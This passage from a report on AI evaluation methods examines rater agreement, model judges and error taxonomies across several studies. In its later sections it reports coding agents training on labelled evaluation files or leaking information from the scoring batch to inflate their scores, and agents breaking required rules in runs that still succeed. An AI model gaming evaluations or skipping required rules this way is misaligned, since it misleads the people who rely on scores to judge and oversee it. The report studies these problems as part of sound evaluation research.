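| Judge with original instructions, first native speakers | 121 | 0.074 |
| Judge with original instructions, second native speakers | 121 | 0.094 |
| Judge with the human instructions, first native speakers | 106 | 0.537 |
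| Judge with the human instructions, second native speakers | 106 | 0.636 |
| The same judge with each set of instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

With the new instructions, the judge's labels agreed with the second group's labels almost as well as the first group's had. They agreed much less well with the judge's own earlier labels.

The judge's original instructions differed from the human raters' in four ways. They counted details the model had "noticed or invented", whereas the humans' definition covered only noticing. They told the judge to look for every kind of failure in every response, which may have encouraged it to find something. They contained no worked example. They also told the judge to grade against the official answer, which caused trouble when that answer didn't match the question. Beesetty changed all four together, so it's unclear which mattered most.

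Both groups of people read the same example, in which a model works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the last step, so they may have agreed partly because they were all looking for failures like that one. Kappa also falls from 0.659 to 0.467 if all 21 "unclear" answers count as Collapse. That is still far above the original judge's figures, so the conclusion about the instructions seems to hold, at least for this category and these school problems.

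### The puppies without spots

The judge also assigned Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did. Beesetty looked at where the excess came from before deciding whether model judges assign Collapse too often.

Almost all of it was in three languages: Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one round of the test, and that round consisted of two versions of a single problem. The judge found Collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers did in that round, but only 1.17 times as often outside it.

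The problem is to find what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots". The answer is therefore 89% in English (801 of 900 puppies) but 11% in the translations, where only 99 puppies are known to have spots.

All twelve models scored zero on this problem in both languages. The Bengali responses typically reached 11%, the right answer to the question as written. The judge compared this with the official answer of 89% and labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses Collapse, meaning that the model had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then mishandled them. The first group of native speakers chose Collapse for only 4 of the 32, and the second group for 8. One speaker in the second group remarked, unprompted, that the question didn't mention spots.

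Beesetty's automatic check had missed the error because it compared only the numbers in the translations, and deleting "with spots" doesn't change any numbers. The check did expose other mistakes, such as a Chinese version of a problem about apartments that changed the answer from 40 to 500.

The faulty translation explains much of the judge's excess but little of the disagreement about individual answers. Excluding that whole round raises kappa between the judge and the first native speakers only from 0.093 to 0.180.

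Beesetty nearly missed this disagreement. In an interim sample from the first six languages to come back, the judge and the native speakers found Collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%). Those were the languages in which the models did best. A human check of only these convenient cases would have made the judge look more reliable than it was.

### Rewriting the codebook

Poor agreement early in a study is normal and often fixable. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 failures of AI agents from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. They labelled each failure by who or what was responsible, its type (from a list of 65), the stage of the work, and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

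In a pilot, agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4. Many cases fell near the boundary between two categories, and the annotators understood the finer types differently. The researchers rewrote the codebook and added boundary rules. For example, when a tool call fails, the agent is responsible if it supplied a wrong value, but not if the outside service was down. If the service returned garbled data and the agent used it without checking, responsibility is mixed. Under another rule, annotators record the stage where the error entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible.

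A second annotator then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. The table gives the kappa between the two people.

| Label | 150 failures from GitHub | 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The clearer rules probably account for much of the improvement, but the second annotator had also practised on a separate set of cases, which may also have helped. In contrast, clearer definitions hardly changed the overall kappa for ACCERS, the airline taxonomy, partly because two of its categories often fitted the same report.

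Li and colleagues also compared the first annotator with a model, DeepSeek-V3.1. For the type of failure on GitHub, their kappa was 0.81, versus 0.65 between the two people. The researchers used software, including a language model, to suggest labels, and these may have influenced the first annotator. The second annotator saw none of the model's output. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the model is a better annotator than the second person, and Li and colleagues sensibly treat the comparison between the two people as the main evidence.

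### When model judges disagree with one another

Most AI studies use a model to label the bulk of their transcripts, so the choice of model can affect the results. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several judge models the same definitions and the same answers from teams of agents. One team apologised and said its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. gpt-oss-120b labelled this an "empty prediction", while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a "wrong fact/entity". The agents had stated no fact about the politician's country, so the second label looks like a plain mistake. The first isn't quite right either, since the reply wasn't empty. The list had no category for declining to answer, so each judge had to pick the nearest one.

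Judges can also differ in which way they err. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, judges built on GPT models mostly erred by failing to recognise successes. They often relied on the last screenshot and overlooked earlier evidence that the task was done. Most errors by judges built on Qwen models were failures they had accepted. Some of these judges ignored a condition in the task, such as finding the "nearest" car park. Switching from one kind of judge to the other would therefore change both the pass rate and the set of failures to classify.

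A high overall agreement score can hide a category on which judges never agree. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studies how a model's reasoning changes when developers compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Two people labelled 300 responses using six categories, with a kappa of 0.906. All 21 of their disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough of its working. Llama 3.3 70B then labelled all 30,000 responses, and a second model checked its labels on a sample of 600.

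| Category | Responses in the sample | Agreement between the model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Skips necessary steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Accepts a false premise | 85 | 38.8% |
| One early error spreads | 36 | 0% |
| Continues past the right answer | 13 | 7.7% |

The judges agreed on 71.3% of the sample overall, but on none of the 36 cases in the category for early errors that spread. One of the paper's main findings depends on that category. After compression, the category's share of the smallest model's wrong answers fell from 15.8% to almost nothing, while the share for skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. Compression may change how the model fails, or the difference may come from how Llama 3.3 labels a compressed model's responses. The second judge's labels don't help rule out the latter.

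Oladri and colleagues flag the category as less certain. The human raters agreed perfectly on it, but they labelled only 300 responses and the model judge labelled the rest, so their agreement doesn't make the finding reliable. As in Beesetty's study, people applied a category consistently even though a model judge's labels for it weren't reproducible.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Even very good agreement shows only that raters give the same answer. They may all be wrong for the same reason.

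In Beesetty's study, a second model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the original instructions and had a kappa of 0.333 with the first judge, compared with 0.090 or less with either group of people. An evaluator who had used only the two models would have seen weak but real agreement, and might have tried to raise it by using stronger models, leaving the faulty instructions in place. A shared prompt makes shared mistakes more likely but doesn't guarantee them. A third judge, Qwen2.5-32b, found much less Collapse than the people did.

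Human raters can also share mistakes. Two people who learned the same outdated fact will agree that a model was wrong to contradict it. This matters especially for false rejection, because a rater can't assign that category without knowing whether the claim is true. Two model judges with outdated training data could both accept a denial that George Foreman has died and still have a perfect kappa. Adding more raters with the same outdated knowledge wouldn't help. The evaluator needs to give raters a reliable answer key, and the puppy problem shows that somebody has to check the key too.

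Agreement between raters also doesn't show that a category is useful. Raters could agree perfectly on which replies contain the word "source", but an evaluator would learn little from this about which requests were needless. When a category names a cause, evaluators still need an experiment to test that cause, even if raters label it consistently.

### Checks before comparing models

Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing failure rates between models: changing the order of the tests, reporting overlap, getting a human sample that includes the hard cases, and tracing one-sided disagreements to particular items.

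1. Let raters give a case several labels, and ask for evidence for each one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this rule for teams of agents. The instructions matter here too. The judge in *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has to include a category even if it only partly fits. That should catch more failures, but it will also make categories overlap more.

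2. Report how often categories occur together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied pairs of agents that each had half the information for a puzzle. They asked four separate yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether either agent had asked the other for a missing fact. In 67% of the failed runs, at least two of the four things had gone wrong. A chart with one label per run would have hidden this.

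3. If each case must have one label, change the order of the tests and report the range. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, label each failed run with the first of seven rules that applies. The first is that the run reached its limit on turns, so an agent that kept making invalid calls until it ran out of turns counts as looping, not as stuck on invalid calls. That may be a sensible choice, but readers can't tell how much it affects the totals unless somebody tries another order. If the evidence for each category is already on file, this takes a few minutes of computing and no new reading.

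4. Have two people label the same cases independently before blaming the category or the judge. They should have the same information as the judge and not see its labels.

5. Give agreement for each category as well as overall. When four experts labelled 100 of the runs in the puzzle study, a multi-rater kappa ranged from 0.40 for whether agents had made unsupported claims to 0.69 for whether they had combined their information. The average of 0.58 would have told readers little about either.

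6. If one rater uses a category much more often than another, read the cases responsible before calling it bias.

The fourth check is the most expensive, and evaluators may be tempted to use one person instead of two. But one person who disagrees with a judge can't show which of them is the problem. With two, the evaluator can choose what to repair:

| Do the two people agree? | Does the judge agree with them? | Where to look first |
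|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | At mistakes that all three might share |
| Yes | No | At the judge's instructions, then at the choice of model |
| No | With one of them | At the definition and its boundary rules |
| No | With neither | At the definition, and at whether the transcripts contain enough evidence |

A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare category to measure agreement. If needless source demands make up 5% of failures, a random sample of 100 failures will contain about five. An evaluator can add cases that the judge labelled as source demands, along with similar cases that it did not, so that human raters can find both false alarms and misses. Beesetty drew the sample of 179 in roughly this way. Such a sample can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because the evaluator has deliberately made it more common.

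## Have error taxonomies changed what AI evaluations conclude?

Writing a codebook and checking it with several raters can take hundreds of hours, as it did for Liu and colleagues' study of coding tools. An evaluator might spend that time if the categories change a conclusion, such as which model is better, how often a system fails or what its developer should repair. But reading the transcripts, or asking one extra yes-or-no question about each run, can also change a conclusion, and in those cases the evaluator could have skipped most of the work.

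### Rankings that changed

The best precedent is from machine translation. Crowd workers had rated some systems in a yearly translation competition as equal to or better than human translators. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in output from the 2020 competition by type and severity. The taxonomy was part of the measurement, since each score was a weighted sum of these errors. The new scores ranked the systems in a substantially different order and put human translations clearly ahead. But the researchers had also replaced crowd workers with professionals, so the change in results can't be attributed to the taxonomy alone.

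The clearest reversal among AI agents is in customer service, where Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 fell behind Kimi-K2-Thinking once corrupt successes no longer counted. The new ranking depends only on whether a run violated any of the six requirements, so a reliable yes-or-no check for rule violations would have produced the same reversal. The six requirements probably made that check easier to do reliably, and developers can use them to see which kind of violation to work on.

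*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction models. In five runs, the agent added the labelled evaluation file to its training data. In five others, it computed features from the whole scoring batch, so its prediction for one case depended on the other cases in the batch. These five scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036, and 0.8036 is still the best score in the study after excluding the runs trained on evaluation labels.

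Removing the rule-breaking runs mainly changes the extreme scores, not the typical one. This matters because people often run an agent several times and keep the best result. Examining how the agents worked showed that the highest-scoring run, which had seemed the obvious one to use, was the most likely to have broken a rule. Two specific checks were enough to show this without a taxonomy. One of them doesn't require reading code, since an evaluator can change the other cases in the batch and see whether the prediction for a given case changes.

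Reviews of coding tests have had similar effects. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gave 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions that METR's reviewers read was ready to merge. Missing tests and documentation were common problems. The reviewers listed the problems by kind, but the main result came from asking whether they would accept the change.

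In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Liu and colleagues used, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The auditors found the faulty tests by reading them and the problems, not by sorting the models' mistakes. Their finding also casts some doubt on taxonomies built from this benchmark, because some of the failures that annotators sorted may have been correct fixes.

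### Seventeen categories for 83 models

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recognize that a model may appear to fail because of mistakes in the test. But none of the 17 categories in their taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, covers such mistakes. Their method, ErrorMap, relies on a language model to detect when an answer marked wrong contains no error and to leave its label blank. A judge can miss this, as happened with the translated puzzle about spotted puppies.

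ErrorMap automates open coding and the grouping that follows it:

1. An analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting its evidence.
3. It picks the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words.
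4. The model then groups the labels into categories, revises these as it sees further batches of labels, and reviews the final list.
5. It assigns each label to exactly one category. It can repeat the last two steps within a category to create subcategories.

In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the different orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The model found all three but gave only one as its final answer, and the analyst labelled this "Incomplete solution set". The label is more informative than a score of zero, which might suggest that the model couldn't solve the equation.

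Under the rule about the first major error, the label in the same case depends on which error the rater picks. Gemini had also stopped checking too soon, without ruling out solutions in which every number is 9 or less. Another rater could have called that the first major error and filed the case under "Incomplete Reasoning".

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each of 35 datasets, roughly 7,000 in total. The most common category was "Missing Required Element" (15.6%), followed by "Specification Misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "Logical Reasoning Error" (9.1%). They conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to omissions compared with faulty reasoning and invented facts.

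Some of these omissions depend on how much detail the reference answer includes. When asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what it does. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides, so leaving them out counted as an omission. Someone with an allergy would also consider the answer incomplete, but it would probably satisfy most people who ask that question.

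A second conclusion, from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, is that about 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH had little to do with reasoning. People regard these three tests as hard because of the reasoning they demand, so this would be an important correction, but it depends on what the researchers count as reasoning. Calculated by hand from their counts, computation and counting errors make up about 28 of the 44 percentage points. Their definition of a computation error includes "faulty derivations", which most mathematicians would call faulty reasoning.

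The comparison of two Gemini versions shows a smaller change. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of five tests. When the researchers sorted both models' errors into the 17 categories, they found that Pro's advantage was largely in computation and incomplete reasoning. They suggest that a customer whose work involves calculations should pay for Pro, while one who mainly needs text might not have to. The categories didn't change the ranking, but they did change the reason for choosing Pro. Scoring the mathematics test separately from the others would have hinted at this reason with little extra work, but it wouldn't have distinguished a miscalculation from a misread question, which a developer would need to know.

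ErrorMap added little to what was already known about GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro. The original MMLU-Pro paper had reported a manual analysis that attributed 39% of them to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. ErrorMap produced five categories of its own with a similar distribution. This is encouraging for the method, since about 3,500 calls to a model gave much the same picture as human analysis.

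Most of the numerical validation relied on another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1% of the analyses of individual errors. To test the categories, the researchers gave it an error with the assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and the alternative is often obviously wrong, such as "Unit Conversion Error" for an essay without a conclusion. When raters disagree, it is usually between similar categories, such as "Incomplete Reasoning" and "Logical Reasoning Error", and a random alternative seldom tests those distinctions.

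The taxonomy also provides little information about the two failures this report began with. "Inappropriate Refusal" made up 1.4% of errors, and "False Positive Detection" (flagging a mistake that doesn't exist) made up 1.0%. Both are probably rare because few of the 35 datasets give a model a chance to doubt a true claim or ask for a source. The automatic grouping also mistakenly placed "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", the opposite failure, under "Inappropriate Refusal".

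### Failures that users never mention

Companies that run chatbots usually don't have an answer key for real conversations, as they would for a benchmark, so they watch for complaints and other signs of dissatisfaction. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked how many failures this misses. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

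Potts and Sudhof explored the data separately, then each read a sample of 100 conversations and agreed on eight "archetypes". Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refined the labelling guidelines by labelling 1,000 conversations and discussing their disagreements. In the final method, three models first tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Opus then used a short report of these tags to choose the conversation's archetypes, without seeing the conversation.

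The researchers preferred this method because the two models agreed with each other much more when working from the report. The table gives kappa for both methods.

| Archetype | What happens | Kappa from the report | Kappa from the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI is confidently wrong and the user accepts it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Silent mismatch | The AI plausibly answers a different question | 0.73 | 0.50 |
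| Drift | The conversation loses sight of the user's goal | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Death spiral | The AI repeats itself despite corrections | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself without admitting it | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Partial recovery | The AI corrects a failure only in part | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Mystery failure | None of the above explains the failure | – | – |

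(Only 10 conversations received the last label.)

The higher kappa values are less reassuring than they look, because two models that read the same summary will tend to draw the same conclusion from it, whether or not the summary is right. The disagreement occurs in the earlier step, where kappa was only 0.49 for "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence". For judging whether a particular user fell into a confidence trap, the 0.92 is therefore much less trustworthy than a kappa from people who had read the conversation.

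Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of noticing. In 12% the user reacted, and the other 9% contained both failures the user reacted to and failures the user didn't. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have greatly underestimated how often ChatGPT failed.

The 79% figure needs a large correction, however, because in 63% of all conversations the user sent only one message. A user who never writes again can't complain in the transcript, so nearly every failure in those conversations is invisible by definition. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. Even that figure is uncertain, since users who are unhappy with a reply may be more likely to write a second message. Still, missing half of all failures would be a serious flaw in any monitoring system.

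Potts and Sudhof also tested whether their results still held for newer models. They took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. Failures fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, which is a large improvement even if Opus was lenient when it judged its own replies. They report that most failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable, because the users had no second message in which to object.

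A person or a model could reach the headline result without the eight archetypes, by reading conversations that nobody had complained about and judging whether the AI failed and whether the user reacted. The archetypes are useful for deciding what to do next. For example, silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, where a developer might have the model ask what the user wants before it writes a long draft. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because programmers notice when code doesn't run.

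### The same errors in successful runs

As the earlier figures for incorrect checking illustrated, an error is a sign of failure only if it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In terms of odds:

Odds of failure, given the error = overall odds of failure × (share of failed runs with the error / share of successful runs with the error)

If the last ratio is 1, finding the error in a transcript does not help the evaluator judge whether the run failed. If it is below 1, the error is weak evidence that the run succeeded.

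Comparing failed runs with successful ones changes what a reader would conclude from MAST about which errors to fix first. MAST's most common category was repeating steps already completed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59% of its failed runs and 71% of its successful ones, while incorrect checking was 4.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

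Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used 310 such runs to advise developers to worry less about repetition and to prevent an agent from finishing until outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm, confirms its diagnosis. Here the taxonomy did contribute, because comparing successes with failures required raters to apply the same categories to both. The conclusion changed from stopping the agent's repetition to checking its work, although Sebin and colleagues didn't test whether following their advice would improve these agents.

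It is less clear why repetition is harmless. Sebin and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a system is recovering. However, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* examined repeated tool calls and found no evidence of useful repetition. In most cases, the agent had retried a failed command without correcting it. A stronger agent may simply succeed despite such loops.

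Sebin and colleagues also divide errors into "fatal" and "non-fatal", but they put incorrect checking in both groups at different points in the article. The confusion is understandable, since some models often make this error in successful runs and even more often in failed ones. The ratio of those two rates describes the error better than either label.

### Hiding the outcome from both sides

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an October 2026 study, makes this kind of comparison for debates between agents. In most of the debates, three to seven agents answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The researchers built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. To test its coverage, they asked people to describe the errors in 200 of these debates before seeing the categories, and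 93.4% of the errors fitted a detailed category.

They then used a model to label errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly, without giving it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table shows how common some errors were in each group.

| Error | Correct debates | Wrong debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
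| Reaching a decision together | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question after correction | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that reasoning errors were just as common in debates that ended well as in debates that failed. This is good reason to doubt that poor reasoning caused about a third of the failures, as someone who read only the failed debates might have concluded. The researchers conclude that the two groups differ in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

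That conclusion is partly true by definition, because if agents make a mistake and the final answer is wrong, they have usually failed to recover from something. The definition of one recovery category refers to the correct final answer, so that category could hardly apply to a debate that ended correctly.

The labelling procedure also differed between correct and wrong debates. The outcome was hidden for the correct ones, but for the wrong ones the instructions told the model that the debate had failed and asked it to explain how. Dekker and Woods describe the same hindsight problem in accident investigation. A model that has to explain a failure will probably find more serious errors than one that may answer "none". The researchers acknowledge this difference and advise interpreting only the large gaps.

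Even a large gap may disappear in a fairer test. In another part of the study, the researchers selected 152 questions on which one debate had ended correctly and another wrongly, and had a newer model label all 304 debates without showing it the outcomes. The model labeled premature agreement in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and wrong ones. Two other errors, both failures to recover, were also split almost evenly.

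Factors other than hiding the outcome may also have contributed to the change. Both debates in each pair concerned the same question, so differences in question difficulty could no longer explain a link between errors and wrong answers. The definitions also differed somewhat, especially for one of the recovery errors. But these changes improved the comparison, and they removed nearly all of the apparent difference of 20% versus 71%.

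The researchers used the same 304 debates to build an alarm that predicts, one round ahead, when agents are about to agree too early. It does this better than simple rules or a model judge. But early agreement was about as common in debates that reached the correct answer as in those that didn't, so a developer who used the alarm to interrupt agents might disturb good debates about as often as bad ones.

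### When the categories weren't needed

The debate study's most useful finding for a developer came from outcome scores alone. Giving agents access to relevant documents reduced wrong answers on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Sorting the errors into categories showed that larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority, which may explain why the extra agents didn't help. Without the categories, a developer would still decide to spend money on documents instead of agents.

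Researchers can also borrow figures along with a taxonomy. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* introduces a new design for fault-finding agents and argues that it removes the categories responsible for over two-thirds of observed failures. The paper presents each category's share of failures as coming from its own agents' runs. But apart from rounding, all 14 shares are identical to those that Cemri and colleagues published for seven other systems. They almost certainly don't describe the fault-finding agents, which each worked alone and so couldn't have withheld information from another agent, one of the failures listed.

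The new design did make correct diagnoses much more consistent, and a simpler count explains this better. For each fault, the researchers recorded whether the agent ever saw the component that had caused it, examined it, or named it as the cause. Anyone who knew the true cause could have made this count without a taxonomy. Agents often never saw the component. When the researchers reordered the investigation so that agents reached it sooner, without adding any information, the number of cases that models diagnosed correctly in most of their repeated runs rose by between 14% and 70%.

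A taxonomy can still suggest what to measure. For example, in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied teams of agents, with each team's roles and connections optimised by software for one subject. A team optimised for legal questions scored 41.8% on university science, slightly better than a team optimised for science, which scored 38.9%. Judging by those scores, the legal team's way of working together seemed to transfer well.

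When So and colleagues had a model judge sort 100 records of such transfers into MAST's categories, about 59% of the failures concerned agents' roles or the messages between them. They then created a score for how closely each agent's output fitted its role and how much it differed from the other agents' output. The legal team's score on science questions was only 22% of its score on legal questions. In one run, an agent meant to extract passages from legal texts tried to do a physics calculation. So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination" because the individual models produced good answers without the intended teamwork.

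In the researchers' own experiments, giving a team connections optimised for another subject changed its accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points, which supports the idea that the messages mattered little. But giving it roles from another subject reduced accuracy by 9 to 19 points, so the roles did matter. The categories led the researchers to a good question, but answering it required measurements and experiments.

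### Errors that matter when the run succeeds

An error can be equally common in successes and failures and still be dangerous. The ratio of the two rates measures how well the error predicts the score, and the score excludes harm to anyone the test doesn't cover. For example, an agent that reveals a client's secret may complete its task as often as one that doesn't.

Some of the most worrying behaviour may be more common in successful runs, because it raises the score. The agents that trained on the evaluation labels are an example. An evaluator who kept only the error categories that predict failure would drop this behaviour and might list it as a strength. For safety, it makes more sense to count errors in both successful and failed runs and weigh them by the harm they could do.

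Counting violations across all runs without weighing their harm would exaggerate the danger. *Willful Disobedience* found at least one broken rule in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score. In 11 instances across the wider set of Claude's runs, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator tool. In one of them, it correctly told a customer that $248 and $259 make $507. Breaking this rule is a real fault, because an agent will sometimes get such a sum wrong. But a count that treats correct arithmetic done without the tool and an invented refund policy as one violation each is as poor a measure of safety as the original score.
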